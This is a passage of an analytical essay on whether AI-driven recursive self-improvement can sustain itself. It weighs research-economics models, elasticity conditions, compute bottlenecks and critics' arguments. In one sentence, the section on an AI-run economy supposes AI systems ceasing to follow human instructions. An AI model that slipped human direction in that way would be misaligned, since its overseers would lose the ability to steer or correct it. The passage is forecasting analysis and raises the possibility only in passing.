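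None of this answers Hanson's argument, which is about trade between firms. An AI firm could run without human researchers and still depend on organisations outside its control, if it could keep accelerating only by buying better methods, data and chips from other AI firms. Hanson would be wrong only if a firm could improve faster alone than its rivals do by trading.

### Lambert's losses in the loop

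Other critics focus on how much of each improvement carries over to the next cycle, rather than on the boundary of the firm. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) accepts that AI models are becoming central to AI development, but he expects friction to undermine three things he says recursive self-improvement needs: models that keep producing further models, gains that grow from one model to the next, and a process that does not lose efficiency as it repeats. He expects progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

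His general reason is what Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen called the complexity brake. Allen argued that further progress gets harder as scientists learn more about intelligence. A passage Lambert quotes supports this with patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, as a participant in the LessWrong discussion had pointed out about similar data, humanity achieved the most during the period of falling returns. Progress can accelerate despite falling returns if research effort grows fast enough, and Eth and Davidson argue that AI labour could grow that fast.

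Drawing on his experience of training models, Lambert argues first that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent with access to chips can reduce a model's test loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularised this with his autoresearch project. But a model with a lower loss is not always more useful. Post-training has many goals at once, and a change that helps with one can harm another. Lambert estimates that over 90 percent of the difficulty lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance. He says the best researchers make many ideas work together, which is a different skill from improving one number.

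When he was a doctoral student, from 2017 to 2022, many people expected a field called AutoML to find better network designs and settings automatically, but it never changed his job. He expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but not to replace leading researchers soon. The comparison is limited because AutoML programs searched among options that people had defined, while a language model can write new code and read the literature. The gap between a test score and a useful model is a more serious obstacle, because a loop that improves the wrong measure may get faster without producing better researchers.

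Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running more agents at once. In his example, a researcher gains a great deal from three or four agents. Some people can still benefit from 30 or 40, but very few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks every day, and he expects AI managers to have the same problem. Agents from similar models will also propose similar solutions, so the ten-thousandth agent may add almost nothing.

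He illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction *p* of a job can be divided among *n* workers and the rest has to happen in sequence, the job speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*). When workers can share 95 percent of a job, ten of them finish it about seven times faster than one would. Ten thousand finish it just under 20 times faster, and 20 is the limit however many workers are added. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly argues that when machines do 95 percent of a process, the remaining 5 percent can limit its speed, whether it is taste, creativity or bureaucracy.

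The law assumes that the job and the speed of its sequential part are fixed, but both can change in an AI laboratory. Ten thousand agents can investigate different questions instead of dividing one between them, and a faster model can finish the sequential steps sooner. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the ability to coordinate many workers as a technology that can improve, and cites Anthropic's agent teams as an example. It argues that this technology usually improved quickly enough in the past that a shortage of research effort was the bigger constraint. The balance could change if automation made research effort grow extremely fast. Lambert's objection is therefore strongest immediately after full automation, when the number of AI researchers rises faster than people or AIs learn to organise them.

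The last obstacle on Lambert's list is company politics. He expects human leaders to keep deciding which projects get chips, but he doesn't think this slows progress much. Most of the automated work he describes costs less than $1 million a day, and he doubts that a company would give AI systems billions of dollars' worth of computing power for experiments without human supervision. AI systems would still depend on the leaders' permission even if they became better at research than the leaders, unless the leaders decided to give that authority away.

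Lambert expects AI to automate engineering first and then basic model research, such as choosing designs and settings. He sees no simple way to get from there to new paradigms. Models are good at combining and carrying out existing ideas, but he is not convinced they will discover the next big change in method. He expects this period of lossy improvement to last a few years.

His essay gives an experienced practitioner's judgement but does not measure the losses, so it cannot show that they exceed the gains. A loop can lose most of each improvement and still accelerate if the improvements are large enough. The losses lead to dependence on an organisation or an economy only if something from outside, such as new ideas or more chips, would compensate for them. If agents repeat one another's work, for example, hiring more human researchers may not solve the problem, and the loop may slow down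 instead.

### Capability from use across the economy

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor place the main constraint outside the laboratory. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between new AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and the adoption of those products, each of which can move at its own pace. A laboratory can announce a method in a day, but a hospital may need years to change its procedures, train its staff and satisfy its regulator.

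Developers also learn things from a system's use that they could not have learned beforehand. Self-driving car companies, for example, had to gather experience on real roads and extend the service gradually as it became safer. Workers in other professions also learn much of what they know on the job and never write it down. If general capability depends on such knowledge, an AI developer cannot achieve it by running more experiments on its own chips.

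*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), from the pair's newsletter, argues more broadly that human and organisational change will limit the pace of society's transformation more than progress in AI capabilities will. This is compatible with a self-contained loop. In *AI 2027*, for example, OpenBrain reaches superhuman research ability while most customers still use an older model. Slow adoption of AI limits the loop only if the loop needs something that adoption produces.

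*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* explicitly separates these two matters and lists what adoption might contribute. Sales help justify the cost of training, customers' use produces data, and experience in the field shows developers what a model can and cannot do. The essay also predicts that escaping these constraints would be slow, and compares them to the barriers that Indian drug makers faced in the 1990s. Those companies avoided the West's expensive research system by finding much cheaper ways to manufacture medicines, but even that took years of trials, dealings with regulators and institutional change.

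AI models may need less outside adoption to become good at AI research than to become good at medicine or driving, because the laboratory is where they would do the research. Each time a developer uses a model to run an experiment, the developer learns how well the model does research and can train the next one on the record. The developer also already employs the people who have the unwritten knowledge of AI research. It could therefore make its models much better at AI research while they remained mediocre at nursing or law. That would be enough to run the loop, unless good research requires broader experience than the laboratory provides.

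Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI doubt that automated research would come first or matter most. In *Most AI Value Will Come from Broad Automation, Not from R&D* (2025), they argue that research contributes less to economic growth than people tend to assume, and that investment and the spread of existing methods contribute a great deal. They also argue that research jobs involve so many kinds of work that an AI able to do all of them could do a large share of other jobs too, and that its developer would earn far more by selling that labour widely than by using it only for research. On this view, the acceleration comes from an economic feedback loop in which AI workers produce the wealth and equipment needed for more AI workers.

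The argument is stronger about where AI's economic value will come from than about which work AI will speed up first. Even if research accounts for a small part of economic output, AI may accelerate it first, because AI research happens on computers and developers know it better than any other job. Coding was among the first kinds of skilled work that language models took over, for much the same reasons.

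An economy can run on AI labour, just as a firm can. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of a person who asks an AI system to invent and mass-produce a cure for Alzheimer's disease. The system needs a hundred times more computing power, so it pays a second agent to build a data centre. That agent pays a third to mine silicon and copper, and the third pays a fourth to build a fusion reactor. Almost all the trade takes place between AI systems, and industry can grow very quickly without waiting for human customers.

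*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* nevertheless calls this economy "tethered" to people. A human goal started it, and it still has to deal with property law, power grids, clinical evidence and human judgements about risk. The human goal limits speed only weakly, since one instruction could keep the agents busy for years. Laws and physical construction limit it more, however capable the agents become at research. The argument also assumes that AI systems keep following instructions. If they stopped, the human goal would no longer constrain them, though the mines and reactors would still take time to build.

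## Whether better algorithms can replace more computing power

A self-contained loop would have to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, which no leading developer has tried. Economists have built models of research to separate the effect of better algorithms from the effect of more computing power, and to estimate how much one improvement in algorithms helps in finding the next.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

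Cunningham and colleagues begin with the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation. In their version, A stands for algorithmic efficiency and Ȧ for how much it improves in a given period. Ȧ depends on the number of researchers and on A itself, because earlier discoveries can make later ones easier by supplying better tools, or harder by using up the simple ideas. The economists call the net effect self-feedback and measure it by the elasticity of Ȧ with respect to A.

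The critical value of this elasticity is one. A laboratory that has doubled its efficiency must make improvements twice as large as before to maintain the same percentage growth. If the elasticity is below one, its improvements become less than twice as large, so percentage growth falls. The elasticity is well below one in traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady growth has required ever more research effort. Studies of software and AI algorithms have also found self-feedback too weak to accelerate growth by itself.

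When AI does research, a better algorithm also makes the researcher better. The strength of this core feedback loop is the product of two elasticities: the response of AI capability (C) to efficiency, and the response of Ȧ to capability. If human staff, computing power and other outside inputs stay constant, progress accelerates when

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

where ε(Ȧ, A) means the elasticity of Ȧ with respect to A, and likewise for the others. If the total is below one, percentage growth falls as efficiency rises, and progress fizzles out. At exactly one, growth is exponential, though a slight change in any of the elasticities ends this. Above one, growth accelerates.

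In the earlier example, a laboratory's research effort grew by half, doubled or tripled with each doubling of efficiency. Self-feedback was zero, so the totals were about 0.58, 1 and 1.58 respectively. If a developer also reinvests its earnings, its condition includes further terms, which can raise the total above one when algorithms alone can't.

Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts that end when AI has used up the improvements it is good at finding, unless it learns to make the others. One reason is that AI may be able to improve only part of a training run. Suppose a run spends half its computation on each of two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that process's computation to zero, the run still needs half as much computation as before, so efficiency only doubles. Some processes also have little room for improvement. If the low-level programs that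 carry out calculations on a chip are already 50 percent efficient, research can at most double their efficiency.

### How strong the loop was in 2026

To put numbers into the condition, the economists combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into one quantity, research effort (R). They assume that AI capability affects Ȧ only by increasing this effort. After subtracting self-feedback from both sides and dividing by 1 − ε(Ȧ, A), they get

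return to research × ε(R, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The return to research is ε(Ȧ, R) / (1 − ε(Ȧ, A)), where A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is its rate of change over time, R is research effort, and ε(x, y) is the percentage change in x for a 1% change in y. While efficiency grows at a steady rate, the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithmic efficiency grew about threefold a year. Developers' staff and chips also grew roughly threefold a year, so the return is about 1.

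The economists infer ε(C, A), the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency, from the effect of training compute, assuming that doubling efficiency raises capability as much as doubling training compute. Across past models, doubling training compute added about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. With capability defined as the exponential of the score, this gives an elasticity of about 6.5.

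The only remaining unknown is how much extra research effort a more capable model provides. The product exceeds one if ε(R, C) is greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, meaning that each additional ECI point adds more than about 15 percent to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 percent more productive.

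The available evidence suggests a smaller gain. In a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic's published report on the model), Anthropic staff said that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the gain was zero in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, and spread the fourfold increase over the 16 ECI points between that model and Opus 4.8. This gives a gain of about 9 percent per point, because 1.09^16 is about 4. The strength of the loop is then (ln 4 / 16) × 6.5, or about 0.56, a little over half the required strength.

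The fourfold figure is probably too high. Staff estimated their own productivity, and the economists think they very likely overestimated it. The figure also covers only the tasks people do, which are just part of research, so total research effort must have risen by less. METR's 2026 survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give a loop strength of only 0.14 to 0.28 over the same 16 points. The calculation also mixes models, since the staff survey concerned Mythos Preview and the 16 points lead to Opus 4.8.

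The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is also uncertain. The table shows the same calculation using the estimates Cunningham and colleagues collected. The fourfold productivity gain and threefold annual growth in research effort are unchanged.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | What the estimate covers | Research effort each ECI point must add | Strength of the loop (must exceed 1) |
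|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining at small scale | 42% | 0.21 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining at frontier scale | 18% | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | The whole training process | 13% | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | The whole training process | 7% | 1.18 |

With the highest estimate, the loop passes the threshold. This does not show that self-sustaining acceleration has begun, because research effort may also have grown faster than threefold in the recent period, which would make the return to research lower than the last row implies. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. But the estimates in the table vary enough that the economists' conclusion depends on which estimate of past progress is right.

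They also think that each ECI point adds more research effort than it used to. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 increased research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. An average over 16 points can hide such a change. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced all of the fourfold gain, the recent figure would be about 19 percent per point, above the threshold. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which attributed most of a recent acceleration to AI, is consistent with a strengthening loop.

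The calibration leaves out the gain from running finished models more efficiently, which Eth and Davidson partly rely on. In an extension of their model, Cunningham and colleagues show that this gain adds a second positive term, which could take the loop past the threshold when the core feedback loop falls short.

Early evidence suggests that this second term is small. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and compared their costs with those of human contributors. People needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1 percent gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. The result comes from a single run on one task, and a better model might continue for longer. Still, it suggests that with 2026 models, running many more AI researchers might add little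 once they have found the easy improvements.

### Whether more researchers can replace experiments

In the years these estimates cover, the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments grew together. In a self-contained loop, the number of AI researchers would rise while that computing power stayed constant. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate what would happen in that case.

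Whether better algorithms can replace more computing power depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which measures how easily a developer can use more of one to make up for less of the other. If it is above one, the two are substitutes, and careful thought can replace much of the extra experimentation. They are complements if it is below one, in which case a shortage of experiments limits progress however many researchers there are.

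Suppose research labour grows a thousandfold, experimental compute stays constant, and the two inputs carry equal weight at the start. Under Whitfill and Wu's formula, the growth in research effort would be:

- about 330-fold if the elasticity of substitution is 2.58
- about 32-fold if it is 1
- just under twofold if it is 0.5, and never more than twofold with any amount of labour
- nothing at all if it is 0

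If research labour and compute are complements, adding more AI researchers does less and less to speed up software progress. A software intelligence explosion would then require the rate of progress to rise more than proportionally with the level of software already reached (self-feedback above one). Whitfill and Wu find this implausible because it implies that progress could have exploded with a constant number of human researchers and no help from AI. If labour and compute are substitutes, an explosion is possible, but only if the gains from extra research exceed the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

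They estimated the elasticity from the choices of four developers: DeepMind in 2014–2024, OpenAI in 2016–2024, Anthropic in 2022–2024 and DeepSeek in 2023–2024. When wages rise relative to the price of computation, a company that wants to keep its costs low should use more compute for each employee. The size of the shift reveals how well compute replaces labour. In their regression,

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

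K is research compute, H the number of employees, w the wage, r the price of computation and σ the elasticity of substitution. The constant varies by firm to allow for lasting differences in productivity. The estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour and compute appeared to be strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then measured experimental capacity differently, as research compute divided by training compute, which gives the number of near-frontier experiments a firm can run. An experiment that was informative for GPT-2 may reveal little about a model many times larger, so researchers may need trials close to the size of the latest models. With this measure, the estimate fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would make labour and experiments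 perfect complements.

The two results differ because the price of computation fell while the size of frontier models grew. If the price of a calculation halves and the frontier training run becomes ten times larger, a frontier experiment costs five times as much. Firms devoted a growing share of their spending to compute in both versions of the analysis. If compute was getting cheaper relative to labour, the growing share suggests that firms were willing to use it in place of people. If experiments were getting more expensive relative to labour, firms must have kept buying them because people could not replace them.

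The frontier version relies on particularly weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct record of research compute at most firms, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments the same for every firm and year. They acknowledge that their estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time. Josh You instead estimated that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute in 2024 for experiments and other unreleased training as for final training runs.

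The version based on raw compute has better data but fails a check. If it described research correctly, adding training compute to the regression should have left the estimate roughly unchanged, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to about zero. The regression had only 27 observations, although the years given for the four firms add up to 25. More importantly, all four firms were increasing their compute, so the data can't show how researchers would adapt if compute stopped growing.

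The frontier version also weakens Eth and Davidson's argument that better algorithms would reduce the computing power experiments need. If an algorithm halves the computing power needed for both an experiment and the next frontier model, a developer that uses the saving to train a stronger model can still run only the same number of frontier experiments. To escape this limit, AI researchers would need to keep getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. A laboratory that can learn what it needs from trials a thousandth of the size can run a thousand of them with the computing power of one full-size trial. If the ratio then stayed at a thousand, the laboratory would get this gain only once.

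Developers could test this directly. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, perhaps using AI labour to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Algorithms that need larger training runs

A shortage of chips might also limit the final training run. According to Cunningham and colleagues, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) finds that algorithms improved pretraining efficiency about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Over five years, those rates would produce a nearly 100-fold gain for the largest models and less than an eightfold gain for small ones.

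Gundlach and colleagues' results contradict the assumption that a thousandfold better algorithm does as much as a thousand times more training compute at any scale. This assumption comes from the way researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress. They treat capability as the product of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, C = A × T, and credit algorithms with any gain in capability that extra compute doesn't explain.

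Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme alternative with C = min(A, T) × T, in which a better algorithm helps only if there is enough compute to use it. Suppose T is 10. Raising A from 5 to 10 raises capability from 50 to 100, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more. If the developer then doubles T to 20, capability rises to 400. An automated laboratory in this position could keep discovering excellent algorithms but would get no benefit from them until it bought more chips. The discoveries might therefore give it more reason to buy them.

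This extreme formula is only an illustration, and the pattern may have another explanation. Developers expected more compute every year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that work well at large scale. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would look for different ones, as academic groups with little computing power already do to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that rapid self-improvement on fixed compute may still be feasible, but would require research to change direction. The past rate of progress in frontier algorithms would then be a poor guide to the speed of self-improvement, and the slower rate at small scale might be a better one, at least initially.

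### How quickly the loop can repeat

Even in a strong loop, each cycle takes some time, called the generation time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord explains why this time has to approach zero for capability to reach infinity in finite time, which he calls singular growth. Many economic models treat improvement as continuous, so each gain immediately helps produce the next. In their usual form, a constant elasticity above one is enough for singular growth. If the elasticity falls towards one but stays above it, growth can keep accelerating without becoming singular.

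If improvement comes in separate cycles, singular growth requires infinitely many of them in a finite period, so their durations must add up to a finite total, as in the earlier example of ever-shorter training runs. Durations that shrink towards zero can still add up to an infinite total, as they do if the cycles last 1 year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on. Capability must also rise without limit, but the gain in each cycle can be small and can even shrink, if it shrinks slowly enough.

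Whether a system's capability can reach infinity in finite time depends much more on the length of the improvement cycles than on the size of the gains. A system that gains the same small amount in each cycle can get there if the cycles shorten fast enough, but one that becomes astronomically better in each cycle cannot if every cycle takes at least a week. People can overlook this when they look at doubling time, because it can shrink towards zero even if the cycles never get shorter.

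Ord thinks generation time is very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can redesign the tools and prompts around itself in seconds, but these are a small part of what makes it a good researcher, and the gains would probably run out if the model stayed the same. Better pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

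He therefore expects an explosion to happen in phases. Progress would begin at the pace of human researchers and speed up as AI took over their work and the cycles shortened. Once the cycles could get no shorter, progress would continue at a fast but constant exponential rate, then level off as improvements ran out. Even without further acceleration, a tenfold increase in speed would fit a decade of progress into each year.

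Ord also doubts that any measurement at one moment can confirm or rule out an explosion, because a loop with a strength of 0.56 might strengthen and one with a strength of 1.2 might soon weaken. He treats such figures as limited evidence and would also track how the elasticity changes and how short the cycles can become.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines strength and delay in one model. His measure resembles the reproduction number of an infectious disease:

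reproduction number = potential gain × fraction that survives / rate at which research gets harder

Suppose an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research by 3 percent, but only half of this gain survives testing, training and deployment. The improvement also uses up easy ideas, which makes further research 2 percent less productive. The reproduction number is 3 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.75, so the effect of the improvement fades over successive cycles. If all the gain survived, the number would be 1.5 and the effect would grow.

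In Burtsev's basic model, extra chips or researchers speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, because ideas also run out faster. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence that a loop sustains itself. Compute can still matter indirectly if it increases the fraction of gains that survives. An automated laboratory might produce far more ideas than it can test, and that fraction would then fall as the laboratory added researchers. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this experimental bottleneck.

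Delay then limits how fast an improvement's effect can grow. For a reproduction number R above one and a delay of τ years, the growth rate approaches ln R / τ as research becomes very fast. With R = 1.5 and a delay of six months, the effect could double no faster than about every ten months. Halving the delay would halve this minimum doubling time, but hiring more AI researchers would not reduce it.

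The model also shows how a loop can sustain itself only temporarily. In one scenario, the reproduction number starts at 0.75, rises slightly above one as more of each gain survives, and falls back to about 0.75 as ideas become harder to find. Feedback throughout the scenario, including the brief period above one, brings the model's threshold for broad AI competence forward from 24 years to about 13. In a weaker scenario, the number never reaches one, but feedback still brings the threshold forward by nearly three years. Burtsev chose the parameters for these scenarios to compare mechanisms, and nobody has measured most of them.

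Laboratories that share people, papers and software can together sustain a loop that neither could sustain alone. Suppose two developers each have a reproduction number of 0.8, and each also gains 0.4 from the other's improvements. Their combined reproduction number is 1.2, but each would fall back to 0.8 if they stopped sharing. A loop that passes the threshold only through sharing is organisationally dependent, even if AI systems do all the research at both companies.

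### Naam's estimate and the replies to it

The most pessimistic of these estimates comes from Ramez Naam, a technology forecaster and science fiction writer. In September 2026, he argued that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. On a scale where the threshold is one, this puts its strength between 0.1 and 0.2, well below Cunningham and colleagues' 0.56. But their figure relies on a productivity gain that they think is too high. Using the gains from METR's survey instead gives a range of 0.14 to 0.28, which overlaps with Naam's.

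Naam supports his scepticism with OpenAI's data on its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without human help 86 percent of the time. In the first seven months of 2026, they reached 80 percent success on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, and July was no better than the period as a whole. Extrapolating from benchmarks suggests a corresponding task length of about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, though on different tasks. The gap is good evidence that AI could not yet do AI research alone. It is weaker evidence of how strong the self-improvement loop would be if AI could, because that depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

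Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that using many agents in parallel solves problems faster but adds much less to the difficulty of the problems they can solve, which limits how far parallel work can compensate for weak individual researchers. He finds that forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume far larger gains than experiments with about 100 agents have shown. His own curves for a billion agents extend well beyond anything researchers have tested. He calls the self-improvement loop "probably too weak" and expects to revise this judgement as new evidence arrives.

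Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* presents arguments on both sides. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree with much of Naam's case. They find that AI progress has accelerated but that each further advance takes more resources, and they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Dwarkesh Patel disagrees because AI recently improved so quickly at mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by 2026 one had reportedly solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous unsolved questions. Patel thinks AI research is similar to mathematics because it also rewards persistence and has results that a computer can check.

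Patel estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person, because it would think about ten times as fast and never stop. This answers the claim that AI can't supply enough research labour, but not the claim that labour can't replace compute. Testing a new way to train a frontier model may take a large training run, whereas checking a mathematical proof usually takes little computation. The 50-fold increase could speed up progress a great deal if extra labour can easily replace experiments, but if researchers need more experiments to make use of the extra labour, most of the added researchers would have to wait for chips to run them on.

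METR's report has led others to expect automation sooner. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi sees a substantial chance, though below 50 percent, that AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027. Earlier automation would not by itself make the loop stronger. Some sceptics quoted in *Iron Makes Iron* point out that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. If that spending produced most of the gains, those gains are weak evidence for what Anthropic could achieve with the chips it already has.

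## Whether the loop needs money, data and industry from outside

Leading developers sell access to their models, raise money from investors, and spend the proceeds on more chips and data. Better algorithms might therefore be too weak to keep progress accelerating on a fixed stock of chips and data, but strong enough when combined with the purchases they help pay for. In that case, the developer would depend on customers, investors and suppliers for as long as progress kept speeding up.

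### How income becomes capability

Cunningham and colleagues trace these economic feedback loops step by step. A more capable model does more of the work that customers will pay for, which raises the developer's income. The developer can spend the extra income on:

- training compute, which allows a larger training run for the next model
- data, which gives the next model more to learn from
- experimental compute, which lets researchers test more ideas
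- inference compute, which runs more AI researchers

Training compute and data directly make the next model more capable, while compute for experiments and inference does so indirectly, by helping people or AI systems find better algorithms.

"Income" can mean the revenue of one firm or the output of a whole economy. A single firm can often buy more chips without raising their price much, but an economy gets more chips only by making them. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that the loop already works for individual firms, although AI's measured contribution to national output is still small.

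Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a general condition for a network of research sectors that improve one another and an economy that pays for the research. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI development. In their version, progress accelerates if the three strengths in the table add up to more than one.

| Route by which a gain in capability leads to a further gain | Strength |
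|---|---|
| Core feedback loop | ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) / (1 − ε(Ȧ, A)) |
| Income spent on training compute and data | ε(Y, C) × [ε(C, T) + ε(C, D)] |
| Income spent on experimental and inference compute | ε(Y, C) × [ε(Ȧ, E) + ε(Ȧ, K)] × ε(C, A) / (1 − ε(Ȧ, A)) |

As before, A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ its improvement in a given period, and C capability. Y is income, T training compute, D data, E experimental compute and K the inference compute that runs AI researchers. Each row gives the percentage gain in capability that an initial 1 percent gain produces through one route. If more capable AI brought in no extra income, both economic rows would be zero, and only the condition for algorithms would remain.

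The formula assumes that a developer with 1 percent more income adds 1 percent more of each input. It also assumes that self-feedback is below one and that training compute and data cannot sustain an acceleration by themselves. If they could, progress would speed up even if algorithms never improved, because revenue from each model would pay for a sufficiently larger successor.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that self-feedback is zero, that 1 percent better algorithms make AI 1 percent more capable, and that 1 percent more capability raises the rate of algorithmic improvement by 0.6 percent. The core loop then has a strength of 0.6, so if nothing else grows, it dies out, with each doubling of efficiency taking about a third longer than the one before.

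Now suppose the developer reinvests its income, which rises by 0.2 percent for each 1 percent gain in capability. One percent more training compute makes AI 1 percent more capable, and 1 percent more data makes it 0.5 percent more capable, so reinvesting in training compute and data adds 0.2 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.3 to the strength of the loop. One percent more experimental compute speeds up algorithmic improvement by 0.7 percent, and 1 percent more inference compute speeds it up by 0.3 percent, so reinvesting in these adds 0.2 × (0.7 + 0.3) = 0.2. With the 0.6 from the loop without reinvestment, the total is 1.1, and progress accelerates.

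| Input that stops growing | Total strength | Percentage growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | Rises |
| Data | 1.0 | Stays constant |
| Training compute | 0.9 | Falls |
| Experimental and inference compute | 0.9 | Falls |
| All chips | 0.7 | Falls |
| All chips and data | 0.6 | Falls |

This is a precise version of an organisationally dependent loop. The acceleration would end if the developer could get no more data, even if AI systems were doing all of the research. By contrast, a developer whose core loop had a strength of 1.1 would accelerate without any income, even if suppliers refused to sell it more chips.

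The economists would call both cases self-sustaining, because they treat purchased chips and data as products of the system. But in the dependent case that system includes the customers and chip makers as well as the developer, so no single company could continue the acceleration alone.

In the 2026 calibration, the core loop had a strength of about 0.56, so the economic channels would have to add 0.44 to reach 1. The calibration set the elasticity of capability with respect to training compute at 6.5. Dividing 0.44 by 6.5 gives about 0.07, so training compute alone could supply the missing 0.44 if each additional ECI point led the developer to buy about 7 percent more of it. Nobody has measured this response. Developers' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but that figure does not show how much of the growth came from better models. Cunningham and colleagues left the economic loops out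 of their calibration, partly because they expect these loops to be slower, and they list estimating the full condition as future work.

### Explosive growth in a whole economy

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues put numbers into a model of a whole economy and explain the result for general readers in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. In their model, growth becomes explosive when each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. Whether it does depends on labour's share of income, how fast ideas get harder to find in each field, and how many tasks AI can do. If AI did the same share of tasks in every sector, including research, growth would become explosive once that share passed 13 percent. At 8 percent, the economy's long-run growth rate would double.

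These low thresholds follow from an assumption about how tasks combine. In the model, each doubling of the work done on automated tasks raises output by the same proportion, no matter how scarce human work becomes. If AI did 13 percent of the tasks in a sector, a thousand times as many AI workers would multiply its output by about 2.5, and another thousandfold increase would do the same. In a real hospital or building firm, the second increase would probably add much less because the remaining human tasks would limit output. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti point out that such weak links make AI's contribution to growth trail off. Davidson and colleagues accept that weak links matter, but find that growth can still become explosive if AI learns new tasks fast enough.

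In one simulation, which leaves out the bottlenecks, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, and output reaches infinity within six years. The paper also warns that an economy only slightly above the threshold might take many decades to reach that point, so a total of 1.1 would not necessarily mean rapid change.

### Three types of intelligence explosion

Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, distinguishes three types of intelligence explosion by what AI can improve. Each type includes the improvements of the one above it in the table.

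| Type | What AI improves | What the developer needs from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training data and tools | Electricity, spare parts and permission |
| Chip technology | Chip designs and manufacturing methods as well | Manufacturers that turn the designs into chips |
| Chip production | The number of chips as well | Factories, machinery, materials, power stations and building sites |

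Only a software explosion could be self-contained for an AI developer like today's. An explosion in chip technology requires new chips, even if the total number doesn't grow. If a new design let each chip do three times as many calculations with the same electricity, the developer could triple its computing power on the same site, but only after a factory had made a replacement for every chip.

AI might be especially useful in research on computing hardware. According to Davidson and colleagues, the difficulty of finding new ideas has grown more slowly in this field than in others. Automating a task in hardware research therefore brings explosive growth much closer than automating a task in the production of ordinary goods. However, most hardware researchers work for chip designers and equipment makers, so an AI developer would have to supply those firms with its models or learn their business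 itself.

An explosion in chip production relies most heavily on money. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* illustrates the incentive with a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and can do the work of an office worker. If the chip earned $20 or even $200 an hour, trillions of dollars would flow into making more. The article describes a world that can run 270 million AIs one year and 540 million the next, because chip production doubles annually. Earnings per chip would fall as AI workers became more common, and chip makers could raise their prices to take a share of the profit, but the margin is wide enough that the chips would remain profitable after a good deal of both. In this scenario, the loop could not run without outsiders, but they would have a strong financial incentive to take part.

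### Data where answers can be checked

Data may be the easiest input for a developer to learn to make for itself. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, AI companies' spending on outside data has risen within two years to billions of dollars a year. They spend tens of billions on compute, some of which they use to produce data. Some guesses put that share at around 20 percent, which would mean each company spends billions more making data internally.

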